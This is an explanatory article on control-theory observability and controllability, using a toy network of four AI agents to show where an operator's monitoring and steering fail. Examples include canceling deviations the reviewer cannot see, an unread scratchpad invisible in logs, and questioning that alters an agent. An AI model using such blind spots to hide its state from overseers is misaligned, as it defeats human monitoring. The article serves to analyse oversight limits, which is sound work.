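# Observability and controllability, and their extension to networks of AI systems under partial observation

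## State, input, output and partial observation

Observability and controllability are properties of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite time uniquely determine its starting state. It is controllable if allowed inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced both ideas around 1960, with machines such as aircraft and chemical reactors in mind. They became standard in control engineering, and more recently network scientists have applied them to power grids, living cells and communication networks. In groups of AI agents that hand work to one another, they concern how much an outsider can infer about what is happening inside the group and how far an outsider can steer it.

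### The state-space model

Inputs are what someone can do to a system from outside, and outputs are what someone can measure about it. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) uses a car as one of its examples. The accelerator and steering wheel supply the inputs, and the speedometer reading is an output.

The state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and any random disturbances, determines how the system will evolve. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, use the example of a stick balanced on a palm. Predicting the stick's motion requires both the position and the velocity of its top, because two sticks in the same position may be falling in opposite directions. Once both are known, the stick's earlier motion is not needed. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described the state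 as the least information about the past that suffices to predict the past's effect on the future.

In discrete time, where the system moves in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the standard linear model has two equations:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state, which is a list of $n$ numbers. $u(t)$ is the list of inputs, and $y(t)$ is the list of outputs. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices of fixed numbers. The first equation gives the next state from the present state and input, and the second gives the output from the present state.

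In a network where each node has one state variable, the entry $a_{ij}$ of $A$ is the strength with which node $j$ acts on node $i$, so columns stand for senders and rows for receivers. A zero means there is no link. The diagonal entries give what each node carries over from its own previous value. A nonzero entry in row $i$ of $B$ means that an input reaches node $i$ directly, which makes it a driver node in the wide sense used here. Liu and Barabási call every such node an actuator and reserve "driver" for those that do not share an input signal. In the simplest case, each row of $C$ picks out one sensor node, which is a node whose value is measured directly.

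The model is linear, meaning that doubling every cause doubles the effect and that the effects of separate causes add up. This is a strong assumption, but Liu and Barabási defend it as a starting point on several grounds. They argue that it fits some real problems well, including models in which a group of agents comes to agree and each agent's state is its opinion. It also approximates many nonlinear systems near an equilibrium, such as the stick when it is almost upright.

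### Four agents as a running example

Take a network of four AI agents. A planner (node 1) instructs two workers (nodes 2 and 3), and both workers report to a reviewer (node 4). The state of each agent is a single number, its deviation from its task. Zero means that the agent is on task, and positive and negative values are departures in opposite directions, say too long and too short. Each agent keeps 0.5 of its deviation from one step to the next, and every link passes on 0.5 of the sender's deviation. Then

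$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

For instance, the last row sets the reviewer's next deviation to half the sum of the current deviations of the reviewer and the two workers. Suppose an operator can correct only the planner and read only the reviewer. Then $B$ is the column $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $C$ is the row $(0, 0, 0, 1)$.

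If the planner starts with a deviation of 1, everyone else starts at zero and the operator does nothing, the deviation spreads like this:

| Step | Planner | Each worker | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

By the time the reviewer's deviation peaks, the planner is nearly back on task. An operator who judged the whole group by the reviewer's reading would be wrong about every other agent.

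The coefficients in this teaching model are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not measurements from an AI system. There is no reason to expect that one number can describe a real agent's state.

### Partial observation and noise

The operator in the example works under partial observation, meaning that the outputs do not show the whole state directly. This is normal for anyone who deals with a complicated system, and it does not always prevent them from working out the state. Someone who sees only the position of the balanced stick cannot tell its velocity from a single glance, but can work it out from successive positions, so the stick is still observable. Partial observation describes what the outputs show at one moment, while observability depends on whether the state can be worked out from a whole run of outputs together with the inputs.

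Noise makes the task harder. Welch and Bishop (2004), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, add a random term to each equation:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + v(t)$$

The term $w$ is process noise, a random disturbance to the state, and $v$ is measurement noise, a random error in the reading. The tutorial *The Discrete Kalman Filter* lists the usual assumptions, which are that $w$ and $v$ are independent of each other, white (the noise at one step carries no information about the noise at another) and normally distributed.

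Process noise and measurement noise affect the system differently. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different work on different occasions. In the four-agent model, this variation would count as process noise, and it spreads from one agent to another. A disturbance of 0.1 to the planner reaches the reviewer as 0.05 two steps later and as 0.075 the step after that. Measurement noise is more like a grader giving the same text two different scores. An error of 0.1 in reading the reviewer makes one entry in the record wrong but doesn't affect any of the four agents unless the operator acts on the bad reading, which feeds the error back in as an input.

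When there is noise, an observer generally cannot recover the starting state exactly. At best, the observer can have a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief state. Kalman avoided this complication by defining observability for the system without random disturbances. His definition therefore gives an upper limit on what can be determined from the outputs, because noisy outputs cannot settle anything that noiseless outputs from the same sensors leave undetermined.

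### A large log can leave the state undetermined

Software engineers call a system observable to the extent that it emits logs (records of events), traces (the path of a request through the components) and measurements that people can search and put on dashboards. In the technical sense, a system is observable if the data determine a single state, which even a large amount of data may fail to do.

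In the four-agent example, suppose that worker 2 starts with a deviation of 1 and the others start at zero. With no inputs, the reviewer's readings are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and so on. If worker 3 starts with the deviation instead, the readings are the same at every step, because the reviewer receives only the sum of what the workers pass on. Even with a million error-free readings, the operator could not tell which worker started with the deviation. If worker 2 starts at 1 and worker 3 at −1, the two deviations cancel and the reviewer's reading stays at zero, so the operator sees no sign that two of the four agents are off task.

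If the operator reads worker 2 as well as the reviewer, two consecutive steps give four numbers, which are enough to determine the whole state where a million were not. Again with no inputs, worker 2's second reading is half the sum of the planner's first value and its own, so the operator can solve for the planner's first value. The reviewer's second reading then gives worker 3's first value in the same way. Detailed tracing will often help too, but it does so by adding rows to $C$.

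Kalman proved a general version of this for linear systems in 1963. Experiments that start with the system at rest and record only its inputs and outputs determine only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, so different internal systems can fit the same record. The simplest case comes from *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017). If extra variables are attached to any system, and they respond to the inputs and the rest of the state but never affect that state or the output, the input-output record does not change. A scratchpad that an agent writes to but never reads would be such a variable, and it would be undetectable from the record until the agent began to read it.

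### Influence is not control

A similar gap separates controllability from having some effect. The operator who instructs the planner influences all four agents, since the planner's deviation reaches both workers after one step and the reviewer after two. But the planner acts on the two workers identically. Subtract the third row of the model from the second and the planner's term drops out:

$$x_2(t+1) - x_3(t+1) = 0.5\,[x_2(t) - x_3(t)]$$

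No input appears in this equation, so if the workers start equal, they stay equal whatever the operator does. If one is off task and the other is not, any instruction to the planner that corrects the first pushes the second off task by the same amount.

Liu and Barabási make the same point with a hub that drives two other nodes. If the state starts at zero, an input at the hub can move it only within a plane where the values of the two outer nodes keep a fixed ratio. A second input applied directly to one of the outer nodes removes this restriction. Likewise, an operator who can also instruct worker 2 directly can bring all four agents to any chosen values in two steps.

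How much the missing control matters depends on how quickly the gap between the workers closes on its own. Here the gap halves at each step and after ten steps is about a thousandth of its original size, so an operator could simply wait. If each worker kept all of its deviation instead of half, the gap would never close. Process noise that affected the workers separately would also open new gaps faster than the old ones faded. Controllability is also a weaker property than the everyday word suggests. A system can be controllable even if reaching a given state takes very large inputs, and even if the system cannot stay in that state afterwards.

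The definition of controllability has varied. In 1960 Kalman required only that each state could be brought to zero by some input, while Gilbert (1963) quotes an earlier wording of Kalman's that required a path from any state to any other. The two definitions are equivalent for linear systems in continuous time, but Bernhard and Deschamps note that they can differ in discrete time unless $A$ is invertible. For example, agents that forgot everything at each step and received no input would all go to zero in one step, so they would satisfy the first definition but not the second. The four agents have an invertible $A$, so the two definitions are equivalent for them. From here on, controllability means the stricter requirement that any state can be taken to any other.

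### What Kalman changed, and what he left open

Bernhard and Deschamps recount that before 1960, control engineers mostly described a system by its transfer function, a formula that relates the system's output to its input in terms of frequency. They worked mainly with systems that had one input and one output, and used states chiefly as a step toward finding the transfer function. Kalman made the state central to the definition of a system. This introduced matrices and made it much easier to treat systems with many inputs and outputs, and systems whose dynamics change over time.

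Kalman (1959) announced the work in a one-page abstract, *On the general theory of control systems*. He had a practical aim, which was to design a controller when some state variables cannot be measured, the measurements are noisy and random disturbances affect the system. The idea of controllability grew out of a puzzle about "dead-beat" control, which brings the error to exactly zero after a finite time. In 1954 this seemed possible for any linear system with one input and one output, but nobody could prove it. Kalman found that it is possible if and only if the system is controllable.

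Transfer functions could also hide the failures. His example, much like that of the two workers, was two identical components side by side, with the sum of their states as the output. A common factor cancels in the algebra, so the transfer function looks like that of a single component and omits a combination of the two states that no input can affect.

Kalman also had the larger ambition of doing for control what Claude Shannon's information theory had done for communication, which was to find laws that hold whatever the equipment. He wanted to know what limits a system imposes on anyone who tries to control it, and how much information control requires. He was still far from this when he presented his paper in Moscow in 1960. In the discussion afterwards, J. Bray, from Britain, said that with 40 to 100 state variables, the difficulty was designing the experiments needed to find the coefficients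 in the first place. Rozonoer, from the Soviet Union, objected that a theory with no results for nonlinear systems was not yet general, and that the two new concepts became unclear outside the systems for which Kalman had defined them. Kalman largely conceded Rozonoer's objection, replying that at that level of generality, basically nothing was known about nonlinear systems.

Both objections apply with more force to AI agents. An operator may know exactly which agent sends messages to which and still have no equation for what any agent does with a message. Liu and Barabási describe communication systems in similar terms, with an accurate wiring diagram but no formula for the dynamics. The agents behave partly at random, and their responses are nonlinear, so no fixed $A$ describes them everywhere. They also adapt, so an input may change the update rule as well as the state. The network may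 also have no single operator. If one company runs the planner, another runs the workers, and a customer sees only the reviewer's report, each has its own part of $B$ and $C$ and its own goal for the state. The linear model alone cannot establish which parts of the theory still hold when the nodes are random, nonlinear, adaptive and controlled by different parties, but it provides exact statements to test.

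## Exact tests for linear systems

Given the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ of a noiseless linear system, we can work out whether the system is controllable and whether it is observable. The pair $(A, B)$ is controllable if, for every starting state $x_0$ and every target $x_1$, some finite sequence of inputs $u(0), \dots, u(T-1)$ takes the system from $x(0) = x_0$ to $x(T) = x_1$. The pair $(A, C)$ is observable if, for some finite $T$, any two different starting states give different output sequences $y(0), \dots, y(T-1)$ under the same inputs.

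Controllability does not depend on the sensors. An observer who knows the inputs can subtract their effect from the readings, so observability does not depend on the inputs. Terms vary between textbooks. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, uses "reachability" for what inputs can do to the state.

### The rank condition

Kalman's test comes from applying the state equation over and over. After one step $x(1) = Ax(0) + Bu(0)$, after two steps $x(2) = A^2x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)$, and after $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of state variables,

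$$x(n) - A^n x(0) = B\,u(n-1) + AB\,u(n-2) + \dots + A^{n-1}B\,u(0)$$

The left side is the gap between where the operator wants the system to be and where it would have drifted without any input. The right side is a weighted sum of the columns of the controllability matrix

$$M_c = [\,B \;\; AB \;\; A^2B \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

with the inputs as the weights. The operator can close every possible gap if and only if these columns can be combined into any list of $n$ numbers. That requires $n$ independent columns, or in other words a matrix of rank $n$.

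If an operator who starts from zero cannot reach a state in $n$ steps, they cannot reach it in any larger number of steps. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, $A^n$ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of $A$. Chen points out in *Controllability and Observability* that adding $A^nB$ and later terms therefore never raises the rank.

The test for observability has the same form. With no inputs, the readings are $y(0) = Cx(0)$, $y(1) = CAx(0)$, $y(2) = CA^2x(0)$ and so on. These equations have a unique solution for $x(0)$ if and only if the observability matrix $M_o$, which stacks $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$, has rank $n$.

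For the four agents, with an input at the planner and a sensor at the reviewer, the two matrices are

$$M_c = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix} \qquad M_o = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.375 & 0.375 & 0.125 \end{bmatrix}$$

The columns of $M_c$ are the successive states that follow a single push of size 1 at the planner. The two workers have the same value in every column, so two rows are identical and the rank is 3. Starting from zero, the operator can reach exactly the states in which the workers have equal values. The two workers' columns in $M_o$ are identical, so the rank is again 3, and equal and opposite deviations in the workers cancel in the output.

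### The eigenvalue test

The rank of $M_c$ is the number of independent directions in which the operator can move the state. The Popov-Belevitch-Hautus (PBH) test, developed in the 1960s, shows which patterns the operator cannot move and how fast each one grows or fades.

The test uses eigenvectors, which are patterns that $A$ rescales without changing their shape. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. A left eigenvector is a list of weights $w$ for which $w^\top A = \lambda w^\top$. Multiplying the state equation by these weights gives

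$$w^\top x(t+1) = \lambda\, w^\top x(t) + w^\top B\,u(t)$$

If a nonzero vector $w$ satisfies $w^\top A = \lambda w^\top$ and $w^\top B = 0$, the combination of state variables $w^\top x$ is multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step, whatever the operator does. Lall proves in *Invariant subspaces* that every failure of controllability involves such a combination. Equivalently, $(A, B)$ is controllable if and only if the matrix $[\lambda I - A \;\; B]$ has rank $n$ at every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Observability fails if and only if there is a nonzero pattern $v$ with $Av = \lambda v$ and $Cv = 0$. A system that starts in that pattern stays in it, and the sensors read zero throughout.

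The four-agent matrix has only one eigenvalue, 0.5. The weights $w = (0, 1, -1, 0)$ give the difference between the workers and satisfy both conditions for a failure of controllability. The pattern $v = (0, 1, -1, 0)$, in which the workers deviate in opposite directions, satisfies both conditions for a failure of observability. In both cases, the gap between the workers halves at each step because the eigenvalue is 0.5.

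The PBH test also shows that no single input signal can control the four agents, even if the operator broadcasts it to all of them in any chosen proportions. The matrix $0.5I - A$ has rank 2, and adding one column can raise the rank to 3 at most, while control requires rank 4. Kalman proved in 1960 that, in general, one input can be enough only if no eigenvalue has two or more independent eigenvectors. The same limit applies to a single sensor, even one that reads a weighted sum of all four agents.

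### Duality

The two failures match because observability and controllability are dual to each other. The transpose of $M_o$, in which rows become columns, is

$$M_o^\top = [\,C^\top \;\; A^\top C^\top \;\; \dots \;\; (A^\top)^{n-1}C^\top\,]$$

The transpose of the observability matrix is the controllability matrix of a system with $A^\top$ in place of $A$ and $C^\top$ in place of $B$. Transposing a matrix does not change its rank, so $(A, C)$ is observable if and only if $(A^\top, C^\top)$ is controllable.

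Transposing $A$ reverses every link in the network, and transposing $C$ turns each sensor into an input. The four agents' states can therefore be worked out from the reviewer's readings exactly when the reversed network, in which the reviewer instructs the workers and the workers instruct the planner, can be steered through the reviewer. The reversed network has the same shape as the original with the planner and reviewer swapped, so both tests give the same answer.

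Because of duality, each theorem and algorithm has to be worked out only once. Kalman used duality to show that choosing the best inputs for a system and estimating a signal from noisy measurements lead to the same calculation. Engineers had previously treated the two as separate subjects.

### Making the workers different

Suppose worker 3 keeps 0.3 of its deviation at each step instead of 0.5, and nothing else changes. The controllability matrix becomes

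$$M_c = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.245 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −0.0025. Because this is not zero, the matrix has full rank, 4, and the operator can now control all four agents through the planner. The planner still sends both workers the same thing, but worker 3 forgets it faster, so the operator can time the instructions to create or remove a difference between them.

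The reviewer's readings now also determine the whole state. If worker 2 starts with a deviation of 1, the first three readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If worker 3 starts with that deviation instead, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.4.

The lecture notes *Controllability* contain a mechanical version, in which a person balances two sticks on one hand. Every combination of angles and speeds is reachable if and only if the sticks have different lengths. In both examples, identical parts are the problem. An operator who runs several copies of one agent with the same instructions builds this symmetry into the group, at least to the extent that a linear model describes it.

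Joining systems can also destroy properties that each one had. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gives an example of two systems that are each controllable and observable alone but form a chain that is neither when connected in series. He proved that if all the eigenvalues are distinct, the uncontrollable patterns in such a chain belong to the downstream system and the unobservable ones to the upstream system. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough to show that an operator can steer or observe a pipeline made from them.

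### The four parts of a linear system

Kalman and Gilbert showed that a suitable change of coordinates divides any linear system into up to four parts, according to whether the inputs can steer each part and whether the outputs reveal it. This is now called the Kalman decomposition. For the original four agents, the useful coordinates are the planner's deviation $p$, the sum $s$ and difference $d$ of the workers' deviations, and the reviewer's deviation $r$:

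$$p(t+1) = 0.5\,p(t) + u(t), \qquad s(t+1) = p(t) + 0.5\,s(t)$$
$$r(t+1) = 0.5\,s(t) + 0.5\,r(t), \qquad d(t+1) = 0.5\,d(t)$$

The input passes along a chain from $p$ to $s$ to $r$, where the operator reads it. The difference $d$ has no connection to the chain in either direction. The group therefore has only two of the four parts, but small additions would supply the others:

| Part | Example in a group of agents |
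|---|---|
| Controllable and observable | The planner, the sum of the workers and the reviewer |
| Controllable but unobservable | A running log that the planner adds to and nobody reads |
| Uncontrollable but observable | An outside data source that the reviewer relies on and the group cannot alter |
| Neither | The difference between two identical workers |

A controllable part never affects an uncontrollable one, because if it did, the operator could steer the uncontrollable part through it. Likewise, an unobservable part never affects an observable one. Kalman proved that the number of state variables in each part does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

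His electrical example was a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor, in which the applied voltage was the input and the current was the output. No part of this system was both controllable and observable. The voltage could steer the sum of the magnetic flux and the electric charge, but the sum had no effect on the current. The difference between them did affect the current, but the voltage could not change that difference. If the difference started at zero, the circuit would respond exactly as a resistor does, so an experimenter who measured only voltage and current would have no reason to suspect that it stored energy.

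### When the missing parts die out by themselves

Many operators don't need full controllability or observability. The operator of the four agents, for example, can wait for the gap between the workers to close. Control engineers use two weaker properties for such cases. A system is stabilizable if every pattern the inputs cannot affect dies out by itself, and detectable if every pattern the outputs cannot show dies out by itself. In discrete time, a pattern dies out when its eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1, so for these properties the PBH test has to hold only at eigenvalues of magnitude 1 or more.

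According to UC Berkeley's *Review of some topics for infinite-horizon control and estimation* (2016), stabilizability is equivalent to the existence of a matrix $K$ for which the feedback rule $u = -Kx$ makes every deviation converge to zero. Full controllability also lets the designer choose the closed-loop eigenvalues, and so how quickly the deviations fade. The operator of the original four agents can speed up the recovery of the planner, the reviewer and the workers' sum, but the difference between the two workers will still halve at each step.

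Kalman's 1960 theorem on optimal control concerns the sum of squared errors over all future steps, where each step counts $\mu$ times as much as the one before. A control law that keeps this sum finite exists for every value of $\mu$ if and only if the system is controllable. When all steps count equally ($\mu = 1$), the weaker property, stabilizability, is enough. The square of the gap between the workers falls to a quarter at each step, so its weighted sum is finite as long as $\mu$ is less than 4.

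The missing control matters more when there is noise. If each worker receives its own random disturbance at every step, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between them keeps fluctuating, and its standard deviation settles at about $1.6\sigma$. If both workers kept 0.9 of their deviations instead of 0.5, it would settle at about $3.2\sigma$. The system would still be stabilizable, but no instruction to the planner could reduce the standard deviation in either case.

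Patterns that persist or grow are a more serious problem. The planner's unread log keeps everything, so its eigenvalue is 1 and a group with such a log is not detectable. This is harmless while the log affects nothing. Gilbert warned about "hidden instabilities", growing patterns that do not appear in the relation between input and output. Once such a pattern becomes large, it can damage the equipment or cause nonlinear effects that the model left out.

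### State observers

Feedback of the form $u = -Kx$ requires the state, which the operator usually cannot see. The usual solution is a state observer, a program that runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and corrects the copy whenever its predicted output differs from the measured one:

$$\hat{x}(t+1) = A\hat{x}(t) + Bu(t) + L\,[\,y(t) - C\hat{x}(t)\,]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimate of the state, and the matrix $L$ sets how strongly each estimated value responds to a prediction error. Kalman described such a scheme in 1960. Luenberger (1964) showed that the observer, which engineers now call the Luenberger observer, is itself a linear system and can be simpler when more outputs are available.

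Subtracting this equation from the state equation shows that the estimation error $e = x - \hat{x}$ follows

$$e(t+1) = (A - LC)\,e(t)$$

The inputs cancel because they affect the system and its copy equally. Some gain $L$ makes the error decay to zero if and only if the system is detectable. If the system is observable, the designer can also choose how fast the error decays.

For the original four agents, take the gains $L = (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.5)$ and an observer whose initial estimate is zero, meaning that every agent is on task. Suppose the planner actually starts with a deviation of 1. The reviewer's readings at steps 0 and 1 are zero, so the estimate stays at zero. The reading at step 2 is 0.5 instead of the predicted zero. Multiplying this error by the gains gives an estimate for step 3 of 0.125 for the planner, 0.375 for each worker and 0.75 for the reviewer, which exactly matches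 the true deviations.

If only worker 2 had started with the deviation, worker 2's value at step 3 would be 0.125 and worker 3's would be zero. The observer would estimate the sum correctly but assign half of it, 0.0625, to each worker. The error in the difference halves at each step, and no choice of gains can make it shrink faster.

High gains also pass on measurement noise. An error of 0.1 in reading the reviewer adds 0.15 to the next estimate of the reviewer's deviation. A common rule of thumb, described by the engineering society IEEE, is to make the observer's error fade three to five times as fast as the slowest part of the controlled system. When the designer knows how large the noises are, the Kalman filter gives the gains that minimise the expected squared error.

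### The separation principle

With the estimate in place of the state, the feedback rule becomes $u = -K\hat{x}$, and the state follows

$$x(t+1) = (A - BK)\,x(t) + BK\,e(t)$$

The error $e$ does not depend on $K$, so the eigenvalues of the combined system are those of $A - BK$ together with those of $A - LC$. The combined system is stable if the controller would stabilize the system using the true state and the observer's error dies out, so an engineer can design the controller and the observer separately.

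The separation principle is a stronger claim, about the best possible performance. The aim is to minimise the expected sum of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ over time, where $Q$ and $R$ set the weights on deviations and inputs. Under this principle, the best control law of any kind, linear or not, estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then applies the $K$ that would be best if the estimate were the true state.

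*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) contains a proof for continuous time. Apart from terms the operator cannot change, the expected cost has two parts. The first depends on how far the input departs from $-K\hat{x}$, and is zero when the input equals $-K\hat{x}$. The second depends on the estimation error, which the control law does not affect.

The standard result rests on several assumptions:

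- The dynamics and the sensors are linear, and the designer knows $A$, $B$, $C$ and the sizes of the noises.
- The starting state and the noises are normally distributed, and the noises at different steps are independent.
- The cost is quadratic, and the inputs have no upper limit.
- A single controller chooses all the inputs and remembers every earlier input and reading.
- The inputs change the state but do not change what the sensors measure.

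Even under these conditions, proving the separation principle in continuous time requires showing that the estimation error does not depend on the control law, because a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more information from the data than a linear one. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, found that early treatments often took this independence for granted. The usual discrete-time version avoids the problem because each input depends only on earlier readings. Georgiou and Lindquist also extended the principle to some noises that are not normally distributed, but they had to restrict which control laws are allowed.

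Whether separation holds depends mainly on the information pattern, meaning which data the controller has when it acts, according to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025). Separation can fail when the information is divided among several controllers.

Separation can also fail when an input affects the measurement. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps every other standard assumption but lets the inputs alter the matrix $C$. In some cases the standard design's input exactly cancels the measurement's dependence on the state, and the cost is then at a local maximum instead of a minimum. In another case the sensor measures the state only while an input is applied. A controller that starts with an estimate of zero applies no input, so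 it gets no information about the state and its estimate stays at zero. The paper gives one condition that rules out such failures. If the part of the sensor that the inputs cannot alter is enough to make the system observable, the estimation error stays bounded under any inputs.

Asking an AI agent to explain its plan produces a reading, but the question also enters the agent's context and can change what it does next. The separation principle may well not apply, so an operator may not be able to rely on it to design the monitoring and the instructions separately.

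### What a rank test leaves out

The rank condition does not distinguish systems that are easy to control from those that are barely controllable. The four agents pass when worker 3's memory is 0.3. But suppose the operator wants to move them in four steps from zero to a state in which worker 2 is at 1, worker 3 is at −1 and the other two are at zero. The only inputs that achieve this are −200, 280, −128 and 19, and they push the reviewer's deviation to −100 along the way. If worker 3's memory were 0.49, the first input would have to be −80,000. A linear approximation can't be trusted over such a range, so passing the test would have no practical value. *Advanced Control Systems* (Hogg, 2025) notes that almost all randomly chosen systems are controllable, but that those close to being uncontrollable require a great deal of energy to control.

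The test also ignores limits on the inputs. If a single agent's deviation doubles at each step and the operator's corrections cannot exceed 1, the rank condition holds, but the operator can bring the agent back on task only if its deviation starts below 1. At exactly 1, the largest correction only keeps the deviation from growing, and above 1 the deviation grows without bound. Kalman noted in 1960 that a cap on the input bounds the recoverable states in the directions in which deviations grow by themselves.

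Kalman showed that a system that is controllable when the operator acts continuously may become uncontrollable when the operator acts only at fixed intervals, if the interval matches the period of one of the system's natural oscillations. Observability can be lost in the same way. If an agent's deviation oscillates with a period of ten minutes, an operator who checks it every ten minutes will see a constant value.

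Kalman ended the paper by asking whether controllability and observability could be "numeric quantities rather than just abstract properties". The standard answer is to use Gramians. The controllability Gramian measures how much effort it takes to reach each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction shows in the outputs.

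## What the wiring of a network determines

Kalman's tests require every entry of $A$, $B$ and $C$, and for most networks these numbers are unknown. In 1974 C.-T. Lin worked out what can be concluded from the wiring alone, without knowing the strengths of the links.

### Structural controllability

Lin's theory treats each entry of $A$ and $B$ as either a fixed zero, where there is no link, or a free parameter that can take any value independently of the others. A system is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free parameters makes it controllable. Liu and Barabási explain that if one choice works, almost all choices do. The exceptions have measure zero, so free parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would make the system controllable with probability one.

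The four agents show why. Keep the wiring and the input at the planner, but let the strengths vary. Write $a_{ij}$ for the link from agent $j$ to agent $i$, and $m_i$ for agent $i$'s memory, the share of its deviation that it keeps from one step to the next. The determinant of the controllability matrix works out as

$$\det M_c = a_{21}a_{31}\,(m_3 - m_2)\,\big[\,a_{21}a_{42}(m_4 - m_3) + a_{31}a_{43}(m_4 - m_2)\,\big]$$

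The operator can control the group unless this expression is zero. A polynomial that is not identically zero is zero only on a surface in parameter space, and almost any small change in the parameters moves the system off that surface. The parameters of the original four agents lie on it because the two workers have equal memories.

To apply Lin's theorem, draw each input as an extra node with links to the nodes it reaches. The system is structurally controllable if and only if the drawing meets two conditions:

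- Every node is accessible, meaning that a directed path leads to it from some input.
- There is no dilation, which is a set of nodes that receives links from fewer nodes (counting inputs) than it has members.

If the agents have no memory, the two workers form a dilation, because the planner is their only sender. This matches the formula, which gives zero for any link strengths when every $m_i$ is zero. A memory term counts as a link from a node to itself, so if the workers have memory, they are also their own senders and no longer form a dilation. In a network where every node has a free memory term, no set of nodes can be a dilation, and accessibility is the only remaining condition.

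### Counting drivers with a matching

Lin's conditions check a given set of inputs but do not find the smallest one, and a network of $N$ nodes has $2^N - 1$ possible sets to try. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, replaced this search with a standard problem from graph theory. A matching is a set of links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If $|M^*|$ is the number of links in the largest possible matching, the smallest number of independent input signals is

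$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\; 1)$$

The drivers are the nodes that no link in the matching points to. If the matching covers every node, the network still needs one input.

This is because a node can pass on only one independent signal, however many nodes it sends to, while full control requires each node to have its own. The matching pairs each sender with at most one receiver, and the remaining receivers need a signal from outside. The chosen links form separate paths and cycles. Each path starts at a driver, and a cycle can share an existing signal.

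The matching for a small network can be found by hand. Zhao and Zhou (2019), in *Controllability and maximum matchings of complex networks*, split each node into a sender and a receiver and draw the links between the two groups. They then repeatedly find a sender or receiver with only one link left, add that link to the matching, and remove both of its ends. In the four-agent network without memory, worker 2 as a receiver has only the link from the planner, so that link is added first. Removing the planner as a sender leaves worker 3 with no one to receive from. Worker 2 as a sender has only its link to the reviewer, so that link is added next, and no links remain.

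The matching has size 2, so the group needs two drivers, which here are the planner and worker 3. If the matching had used the planner's other link, the second driver would have been worker 2. If each agent has a free memory term, it can be matched to itself. The matching then has size 4, and a single input at the planner is enough.

### Driver counts in real networks

Fast algorithms can find a maximum matching even in networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Liu and colleagues applied their method to 37 real networks. They also randomly rewired each network in two ways. One preserved the numbers of links into and out of each node, and the other preserved only the total numbers of nodes and links. Some of their results are below.

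| Network | Nodes | Links | Driver fraction | Rewired, same links per node | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 12,873 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.083 |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 2,494 | 0.541 | 0.200 | 0.005 |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 0.325 | 0.287 | 0.396 |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 91,826 | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.133 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 2,345 | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
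| Slashdot trust network | 82,168 | 948,464 | 0.045 | 0.278 | 0.00002 |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 2,228 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Gene networks needed separate inputs at roughly 80% of their nodes or more, while the network of 77 people at the manufacturing firm needed only one input. Liu and colleagues had expected something closer to the opposite, because gene networks exist to control cells and people are supposed to be hard to control. These figures are for full control, which means being able to bring every node to any chosen value. Moving a cell between a few useful states may take far fewer inputs.

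They concluded that the number of links at each node largely determines the number of drivers, and that where the links lead matters little. This holds across their whole collection, where driver counts range over several orders of magnitude, but it can be quite inaccurate for a single network. For example, the rewired Slashdot network needs six times as many drivers as the real one, and the rewired food web needs fewer than half as many.

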